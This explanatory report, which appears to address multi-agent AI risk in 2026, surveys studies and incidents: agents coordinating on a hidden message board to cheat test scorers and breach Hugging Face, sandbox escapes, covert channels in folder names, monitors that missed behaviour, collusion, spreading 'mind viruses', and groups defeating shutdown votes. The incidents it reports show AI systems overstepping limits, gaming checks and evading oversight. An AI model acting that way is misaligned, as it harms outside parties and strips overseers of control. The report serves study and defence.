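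Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran such a test with three small open models. They started from a related theory by Charles Efferson and colleagues, which holds that people cooperate most when they meet repeatedly and their group also has a rival. Six agents on the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under neutral labels, so the instructions never mentioned cooperating or defecting. In two of the three conditions, the agents formed two teams of three. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model and recorded how often agents cooperated:

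| Condition | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone, without teams | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Rival teams, with matches against outsiders only | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Rival teams, with matches against teammates and outsiders | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Two of the models cooperated most in the last condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito did not, and Tonini and Galke suspect it understood the game less well, since it answered fewer questions about the game correctly.

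The increase may have had little to do with rivalry, because the researchers also changed the agents' goals. Without teams, each agent had to get the highest personal score. In the last condition, it had to get the highest group score as well. According to the instructions, two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. So two teammates together earned 6 points if both cooperated, 5 if one defected and 2 if both did. An agent that wants a high group score should cooperate with its teammates whether or not another team exists.

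Six of the 15 matches in the last condition were between teammates, and most of the extra cooperation came from those. A common enemy could explain this, but the arithmetic of a shared score could explain it equally well. The experiment did not include a team with a shared score and no rival, which would separate the two explanations.

Tonini and Galke also measured cooperation in first rounds, when agents didn't know who their opponent was. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds in the last condition, compared with 26% to 27% in the other two, and Phi-4 in 43%, compared with 29%. But in the last condition two of every agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent was a reasonable risk. The margins of error also overlap.

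### What a feeling of threat does

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) studied hostility toward other groups, which is one half of parochial altruism. The researchers put 25 agents with different personalities in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. Throughout the simulation, they inserted statements about how each agent felt into its context. Some agents were told they felt that the other group endangered their safety and resources, which psychologists call a *realistic threat*. Others were told they felt a *symbolic threat* to their values and traditions, both kinds of threat, or neither.

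Realistic threat increased hostile actions about twice as much as symbolic threat did, judging by the coefficients in Abdurahman and colleagues' statistical model (0.33 and 0.16). Adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Hostility peaked early and then declined. In their example, an agent disrupts a meeting, insults the other group and shouts about a plan to dismantle it.

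The agents also became more biased towards their own group, and this bias persisted from one hour to the next. Hateful language did not persist in this way or lead to more hostile acts. Symbolic threat seemed to increase hostility almost entirely by increasing bias, whereas realistic threat also increased hostility directly. But agents that prefer their own group do not necessarily work harder for it, so the bias is only indirect evidence that threats strengthen cooperation.

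Abdurahman and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished hostile responses from peaceful ones. When they strengthened it, the average hostility of the model's responses to members of the other group rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the patterns for threat had much smaller effects.

Agents were less hostile in the hour after friendly or neutral contact with the other group. The contact may have calmed them, or agents that were already calmer may have had more peaceful meetings, since the researchers did not control who met whom. Keeping the groups in separate parts of the town reduced hostile actions overall, though members of a large majority remained more hostile than the minority.

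The researchers told all of these agents that they felt threatened. They also chose Mistral models because better-known models, such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT, suppress hostility. The simulation therefore shows how a fairly unrestrained model acts when it believes it is under threat. The turf war suggests how agents might form that belief without being told, by mistaking conflicting instructions for an attack.

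### Groups that nobody set up

There seems to be no well-documented case of AI agents forming their own groups and those groups fighting one another. In the rivalry experiments, researchers assigned the teams and told the agents about them, while in the turf war and the Arena each agent acted for itself.

The July message board, the best record of agents organising on their own, shows little sign of fighting between camps, perhaps because its agents had little to fight about. The rival manifestos in *TerraLingua* look more like such a conflict, but nobody knows how many agents supported them.

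This lack of evidence doesn't show that such fights are unlikely. Few groups of agents have formed without anyone planning them, and for a fight to start, two such groups would have to meet with opposed aims and access to the same resource. Researchers could create those conditions by running the turf war with six agents, two for each language. They could then see whether agents with the same instructions find one another and fight as a team, and whether three teams reach a truce as easily as three individual agents.

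## Can a group misbehave when each agent alone would not?

Developers mostly test AI models one instance at a time. Anderson notes that the only multi-agent tests in companies' published safety documents are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5. A single-agent test can show that an agent stops when told to or refuses to help with fraud, but not that a group of such agents would do the same, because a group's behaviour also depends on how its members divide work and make decisions.

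### Three obedient agents

Suppose three agents run a data transfer and decide by majority vote whether to continue. Each agent votes to stop if a person has told it to, and otherwise votes to continue. A technician notices that the transfer includes private records and tells one agent to stop. That agent votes to stop, the other two outvote it, and the transfer continues.

No agent has disobeyed anyone, but the technician has failed to stop the group. With 1,001 agents and the same rule, the technician would have to reach 501 of them. No test of a single agent would have revealed the problem, though the developer could fix it without retraining any agent by letting a single vote end the transfer. Researchers say that a safety property *composes* if a group has it whenever all of its members do, so accepting correction does not compose here.

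### When waiting for approval looks risky

The three agents never thought about one another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It shows that agents that do think about one another can have a reason to stop deferring to people.

This work builds on *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10. Acting is worth $2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting is worth $6 on average if the person knows the outcome and blocks the action whenever it would lose money. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let a person switch it off.

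Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait only if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it is confident enough to act without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off.

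In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is less than 0.5. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. The table gives the profit agent 1 expects, followed by the profit agent 2 expects:

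| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 expects a better result from acting than from waiting, whatever agent 2 does. Because agent 1 will act, agent 2 does best by acting too. Both agents therefore launch their campaigns without asking, although each would expect a better result if both waited. This outcome is the only *Nash equilibrium* in the table, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

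Each agent acts because it expects the other campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that campaign. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting could not hurt either agent.

### How general is the result?

Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. They prove that individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group when the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. In that case, one agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the other's three options, so it cannot change which option is best.

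When the values don't add up, an agent has to consider how much difference its own action makes. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96, or about 0.38. The variance of the change is only 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The shared budget makes agent 1 less uncertain about the effect of its launch, which gives it less reason to defer.

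The theorem shows that such groups can exist, but not that they are common. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values, but they have published plots for only one. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe two countries' cyber-defence agents that are in equilibrium if both wait or if both act, so each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

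The problem could be better or worse with real agents than in the model. In the model, the two advertising agents cannot communicate or learn from each other, but real ones could compare forecasts or agree to ask the manager. Copies of one AI model with the same data would also be less likely to hold opposite opinions of the two campaigns. But the manager in the model knows exactly what each campaign would earn, which real managers do not.

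Even a single agent's willingness to defer to people depends on narrow assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post, argues that this willingness can disappear if the game is repeated or if asking a person has a downside. In an earlier two-agent model, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) worked out what an agent would have to believe about people to remain corrigible. The theory is a good reason to test whether people can stop a group, but it can't be used to predict how often they would fail.

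### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model. It uses 12 tasks in which doing well for a business conflicts with behaving ethically.

Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and drew on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the organisations, agents with different jobs emailed one another, while the single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before writing the proposal. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published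 account of how its models should behave.

In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also rated single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for organisations.

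The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows how much working as an organisation changed the ethics score, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. They also ignored emails from agents that objected, and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible. A second agent approved the proposal, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

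The hacking group GTG-1002 used the same weakness on purpose. According to Anderson, it had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which it then gave to other instances of Claude, so that no instance had to accept the whole campaign.

Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without an organisation, while GPT-5 mini's agents had trouble even sending emails in the right format. All of these models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that rewarded unethical choices. The results show that agents can behave less well when a developer divides up the work, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

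### Ideas that agents copy

An organisation can misbehave even if none of its agents change their aims, but agents can also change one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to spread them to others.

In one experiment, six agents shared a programming job. The researchers gave one agent a belief and told it to spread that belief by private message. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end of the experiment, its memory file clearly promoted the belief. The belief that AI should rule over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their work and wrote programs to spread the belief, but seriously harmful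 actions were rare.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it in a file. The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to do something, such as create an advertisement for a cryptocurrency. Agents that saved such a message in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up again.

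If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction *p* of its meetings, the idea keeps spreading when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. When *p* is 55%, two meetings per agent are enough. But the idea may change as it spreads. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux computers.

The risk was easy to reduce. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to breed messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Giving agents a task also helped, because they often focused on it and did not pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

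Most of the messages were developed against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more determined attacker might do better against other models. The warning may also be less useful when a message does not ask anyone to copy it. On the July message board, agents mostly passed on methods and files that others had good reason to want.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary agents became more antisocial as they played games with other agents. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, but reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it. A warning about a specific danger may therefore work better than a general reminder.

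### Influence that a reader would miss

In these experiments, anyone who read the messages could see what the agents were spreading. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of influence that is harder to spot. Language models sometimes associate a number with an unrelated idea. The researchers tried every three-digit number on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that instructions to love the number 613 made the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

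The researchers then gave those instructions to the first of six agents in a chain, where each agent talked only to the next, and told it to spread its love of the number. Afterwards, all six named the lion more often than the model normally did, even though the researchers had discarded every conversation that mentioned lions. The effect weakened with each step along the chain.

Conversations about random numbers also made agents name the lion more often, so not all of the increase came from 613. The researchers therefore used random numbers as a control and found that the chosen numbers had a larger effect on average. They also report that a suitable number can make later agents answer questions about common misconceptions less truthfully.

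A filter that looks for harmful content would not flag a message praising a number. But different models associate different ideas with the same number, so the method should work better on groups of copies of one model than on groups that mix models. The experiment used only small models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Memory and shared surroundings

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, by changing something that others later read. An agent's stored memory can similarly affect its own later sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models harmful instructions in one session and tested whether the harmful aim carried over to a later session through memory. The aim led to harmful actions in 58% of runs, with rates from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions described bad values but no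 explicit aim, the overall rate was 18%. If many agents read the same memory, one bad session could affect all of them.

Anderson worries about other things that many agents share, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website. A persuasive text or hidden trigger there could affect thousands of agents at about the same time.

### Can agents learn whom to distrust?

Agents would be harder to mislead if they learned to discount unreliable peers. In the test described earlier, in which one of four scouts lied, Anthropic compared the listener's decisions with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

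Newer Claude models came closer to the second policy, so they seem to discount a liar at least partly even without being warned. But Anthropic scored only the listener's decisions, and a listener could score well either by working out who was lying or by resolving each contradiction separately without remembering who had caused it.

The second policy also relies on the other scouts being right. On the July board, many agents shared a mistaken belief about the scorer. An agent using this policy would have stopped listening to the one peer that was right about it.

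Making agents more sceptical in general would not solve this, because they also have to listen when only one peer knows something important, as in the hidden-profile test. Anthropic compares this to the problem faced by a court, which has to discount witnesses with something to gain but still take a lone witness seriously. Agents have few institutions like courts.

### When many instances go wrong at once

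Developers sometimes present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Anderson argues that a safety case needs more than tests that have found no sign of the model pursuing a harmful aim across different situations. A model can have *context-dependent misalignment*, meaning unwanted aims that appear only in particular situations, and many instances of it can be in the same situation at once.

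Suppose a model behaves well in 9,999 situations out of 10,000. A developer that tests it in 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the remaining situation then arises in code that 5,000 agents are using, all of them may start misbehaving on the same morning. As with other correlated errors, a low average rate doesn't rule out many failures at once.

Agents can go wrong together in this way without planning anything or waiting for a signal. Anderson therefore considers them less dangerous than agents that scheme together, but thinks AI companies still underestimate them. He finds Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, and notes that it recognises context-dependent misalignment. But he expects many of its arguments to weaken as models become more capable and receive more multi-agent training.

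His argument does not show that every shared failure would become a catastrophe. The 5,000 agents might get in one another's way, or people might notice so many failures sooner than one. A convincing safety case would need an estimate of how many instances could meet the same situation and tests of what they would do together.

### Did the board change the agents or gather them?

Anderson sees the July attack as a possible example of agents making one another worse. But he also thinks agents found the message board mainly because they were already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the board may have gathered agents that were willing to misbehave without making any of them more willing.

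This *selection* probably explains a good deal about which agents were on the board, since most of them had tasks no model had ever solved. But agents that want to cheat on a test are not necessarily willing to attack a company. Selection also does not easily explain why so many agents already on the board switched to the attack within a day.

There is some evidence of *influence*, meaning that agents changed one another's behaviour. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that later agents accepted an early agent's mistaken account of how the test was scored. Agents also cited their peers as a reason to continue, though this may have been only an excuse. Alternatively, the board may have changed what agents could do more than what they were willing to do, by giving them a working method of attack.

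Selection cannot explain the results of Shen and colleagues or Papadopoulos and colleagues, because in both studies the researchers decided which agents interacted. In an experiment on the board, researchers would likewise need to assign access to it. They could give many agents impossible tasks, record which ones start looking for ways to cheat, and then show the board to a random half of those that did and a random half of those that did not. Every agent should get the same working method of attack, so that those without the board do not hold back merely because they lack one.

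The table shows what share of agents might attack an outside system under each explanation. The percentages are invented:

| Agents | Selection only: without board → with board | Influence only: without board → with board |
|---|---|---|
| Already looking for a way to cheat | 60% → 60% | 2% → 60% |
| Not looking | 2% → 2% | 2% → 60% |

The result could also lie between the two. If the board raised the rate from 20% to 60% among agents that were already looking but hardly affected the rest, it would have influenced mainly those inclined to misbehave. That would fit Anderson's suggestion that such agents are easier to sway.

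Researchers can't run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack because it has been deactivated. But OpenAI could make a rougher comparison by checking its July records for how often agents that had unsolved tasks and never found the board tried to break into outside systems.

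## What would keep groups of agents under human control?

The July message board developed in steps. Agents found a channel, settled on a common aim, drew in hundreds of others, and created tools and habits that outlasted them. People can try to interrupt any of these steps, but most measures for doing so also make useful teamwork harder, and much of the evidence that they work comes from agents working alone.

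### Taking away the meeting place

In May, agents at OpenAI left one another messages on the server that delivered software. They did not have to hack anything, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files to the server as well as fetch them. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own login and prevent it from reading what other agents have written.

OpenAI withdrew the shared login when it replaced the server in early July, but a new board appeared within three days. Agents now put their messages in folder names instead of in files, as they had before. Clearing a channel achieves little if agents can still change something that other agents can see, or if their training has taught them to look for such places.

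OpenAI designed its later system on the assumption that some barriers will fail. It runs risky code in virtual machines (simulated computers), with one set of network limits around each machine and another around the whole cluster. If two barriers each have an independent 10% chance of failing, both will fail only 1% of the time. But if both depend on the same server, one flaw may defeat both, and the chance of both failing can be close to 10%. In July, a single server provided both the agents' message board and their route to the internet.

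OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found flaws in "almost every one" of the services that still had outside connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also found a way for isolated agents to signal to one another. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and now checks for attempts to collaborate. The exercise is good evidence that separation is difficult, but weaker evidence that it is now complete, because the models may have missed some flaws.

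Complete separation would also stop agents from seeing one another's results, which is what made the teams tested by Wang and colleagues better than lone agents. OpenAI now lets agents communicate only with those they are authorised to contact, which preserves some of this benefit. But agents with an approved channel may still improvise another, since OpenAI thinks they learned to do this from training with an official messaging tool.

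### Tasks that agents can finish or leave

Agents need a shared aim to act as a group, and in July most of them wanted a way around a task they couldn't solve. Developers can remove that aim by setting tasks that agents can complete. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to confirm that every hacking challenge is solvable in principle, state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

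Anthropic had learned the last point from its own incidents. In several tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic thinks this false information may have led Claude to question whether the systems it then attacked were real.

Agents also need a way to stop a task. Anthropic reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent that finds an unsanctioned message board would similarly need a way to report it to a person.

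Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments (sets of tasks with their scoring) that allowed cheating, to test how flawed tasks affect a model's behavior. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that training on flawed tasks can make an agent willing to do what the July agents did, but it doesn't show whether the agent would recruit other agents or follow them.

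Clear instructions may help even when a task is flawed. In preliminary tests by OpenAI, models attacked forbidden systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result does not show how much the instructions alone contributed.

Checking tasks takes time. In April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems.

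Allowing agents to stop may also lead them to give up too early. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its task is broken and, if it isn't, a 20% chance of solving it. Trying will succeed 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), while reporting the task as broken will be right 40% of the time. If both earn the same reward, the agent should report the task, even though it is probably just hard. To keep the agent working, OpenAI would have to reward a correct report less than 30% as much as a solution (0.12/0.4). But reducing the reward for honest reports makes cheating more tempting.

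### Labels, mixtures and disputes

Factions can cause even the groups that people want to fail. In the voting games run by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents split into factions by the model names they could see, even when those names were false. A developer could give agents neutral handles and keep a private record of which model each one runs on. This costs almost nothing to run, but agents then can't allow for a known weakness in a colleague's model, or notice that everyone who agrees with them runs on the same model. Hiding model names also doesn't stop agents from copying favouritism they have seen in their group. If it makes groups more united, it will do so for unsanctioned groups as well.

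Using *varied models* makes it less likely that every agent has the same bad idea at once, but the protection is limited. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between different models. At that level, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent forecasters (1/0.40). Variety also makes teamwork harder, since Hayler and colleagues found that leading models coordinate poorly with different models.

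Anderson recommends running a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Variety disrupts teamwork least in this role, and the agents doing the work can still be copies of one another.

Agents with conflicting instructions need to know in advance how to settle the conflict. Even the agents that reached truces in Anthropic's turf war had to invent a procedure while fighting. A developer could instead give every file one owner, freeze any file that two agents dispute, and have the agents call a person. It could also require the whole group to stop when any one agent orders it to. A shared system could enforce a freeze by locking the file, whereas holds on the July board were voluntary.

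The main drawback of having people settle agents' disputes is the time it takes. If each of 1,000 agents needs one ruling a day and each ruling takes five minutes, the rulings take about 83 hours, or a full day's work for ten people. Agents should therefore settle routine disputes by rule and call a person only when their instructions conflict.

### Whom should an agent listen to?

Groups grow when agents accept requests from strangers. In response to the July attack, OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stick to their original task even when they meet "persuasive peers".

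Too much of this training could produce agents that will not let go of their task. Anderson warns that teaching agents to resist exploitation may tie them more closely to their current goal and make them less willing to accept correction. Anthropic blamed Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena partly on training to resist hostile agents, he reports. But an agent that defers easily is the kind that recruiters on the July board were looking for. The table shows how each type might respond to different messages:

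| Message | Agent that holds to its task | Agent that defers easily | What people would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for help attacking a company | Refuses | Joins | Refuse and report it |
| A peer complains that the agent is overwriting its work | Carries on | Stops | Pause and check |
| The operator tells it to stop | May resist | Stops | Stop |
| A stranger claims that the operator wants everyone to stop | Carries on | Stops | Ask the operator |

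Neither type of agent gets every row right, and making an agent a little more or less stubborn would not solve the problem. The agent has to know who sent an order and whether the sender is entitled to give it. This requires a trusted party to verify senders, and no such party verified the signatures on the July board.

An agent could treat unverified messages as information to check and never as orders. If a stranger reports that a file is corrupt, the agent can open the file and see. An agent that ignored every unverified message would miss useful warnings.

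Developers could also add an AI grader that penalises agents for colluding. Anderson doubts this would be enough, because as long as collusion earns a high reward, agents have a reason to hide it.

### Catching a group while it is small

The July board grew within hours, so people need to react quickly. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

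OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the records from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors, so they may do less well with behaviour it has not seen before.

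An incident on 20 September was a fairer test, because nobody had planned it. A configuration error gave an agent in training limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Dozens of agents could have joined a board like July's in that time.

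Monitoring agents interferes less with their teamwork than separating them does, because they can still talk to each other. But it adds an estimated 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

A monitor that examines agents one at a time can also miss a plan that no single transcript reveals, and as far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring works this way. OpenAI is developing rules that would make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an alert. A single transcript can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat its target as a simulation.

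### What a shutdown leaves behind

Stopping every agent does not remove the files they wrote, the logins they found or the behaviour their model learned in training. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, but people still have to revoke the logins and delete the files afterwards.

To remove a habit, a developer has to change the model. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It then changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version. OpenAI went further after its own incidents, deactivating the research model behind most of the July attack. It also says it will not resume training the model that got online in September. These measures remove useful skills along with the bad habits.

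A partial clean-up might make the problem worse. Anderson argues that removing only some groups will leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. The board's return in July is consistent with this, but it is only one case.

### Which pauses have ended?

Both companies paused work in 2026 while they put new safeguards in place:

| Developer | What it paused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Ended by 20 July, with limited access restored |
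| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to release | Ended after two weeks, in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, in September | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Mostly ended by 31 August, with some still paused at that date |

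OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the first pause to model failures that earlier tests did not capture. The pause was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. The restart date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

Since the October restart, frontier training has had no live internet access, and agents practise on stored web pages instead. This restriction was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) appeared. OpenAI plans to keep it until its safeguards improve, but Engadget notes that the company has not said what improvements would be enough.

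In the same November post, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. It also regularly has teams of models try to contact agents they should not be able to reach. A safety case for groups of agents would need that kind of evidence, along with tests of what the agents do if they make contact.

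Outsiders have only partly checked the new safeguards. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

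### Why test whole groups?

Some group behaviour needs only one agent to start it. If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of leaving the first message, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

When *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 10% for 100 agents, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. A developer that tested 100 agents would probably see no message, but would almost certainly see one when it ran 10,000.

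Progress with single agents can therefore be misleading. Anthropic now gives its models a hacking task that they can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Even at a 30% rate, at least one of ten agents acting independently would take such an action about 97% of the time. If the agents shared a channel, that agent could pass its method to the other nine.

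To test a group, researchers would give the same tasks to agents with and without a shared channel, and vary the number of agents. They could plant a recruiter and count how many agents join, refuse or report it. They could also tell one agent to stop and see whether the rest do. These tests are expensive because many agents must run for a long time, and they need a well-sealed environment because the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

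### Who should investigate afterwards?

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Investigators could then find out whether instances colluded, what in training caused it, and whether the developer's fix addresses that cause. METR acknowledges that this could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

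Wijk and colleagues had much less access at OpenAI, so they had to leave it largely to the company to investigate how training produced the behaviour, which was the most useful question for prevention. A company also has influence over what investigators write if it can decline to invite them back.

Companies have reasons to limit access. Transcripts can contain unpatched security flaws and other firms' private data, and a model that has attacked outsiders is dangerous to run. These risks justify using secure premises and removing specific details, but they don't justify letting the company choose the questions. Legislators could give investigators a right to the evidence, as many countries do for air crashes.

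Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. These incidents all involved single agents, so the investigation may reveal little about groups.

Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find incidents it had missed. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, when one incident had already gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's first search then missed the January break-in by Opus 4.6, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

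## How likely is large-scale collective action by AI systems against human wishes?

The likelihood depends on how large the action is and how long it lasts. Hundreds of copies of one model have already attacked a company together, and something similar will probably happen again if agents with impossible tasks can communicate with one another. A group that stayed hidden inside an AI company for months would be a much bigger step, though it would require only one developer's models and mistakes. AI systems from many developers are less likely to join together and take power from people in the next few years, because agents from rival companies would have to side with one another. Nobody has enough evidence to put a reliable percentage on any of these.

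### Five conditions, and why multiplying them misleads

To act together against people's wishes, agents need a common aim, a way to communicate or predict one another, enough trust, enough capability, and some way to keep going once people notice them. OpenAI's agents in July met undemanding versions of most of these conditions:

| Condition | On the July message board | To take power and keep it |
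|---|---|---|
| Common aim | Getting past a test's scorer | An aim that survives the end of any one task |
| Communication or prediction | A server that OpenAI had left open | Channels that people cannot cut, or no need for channels |
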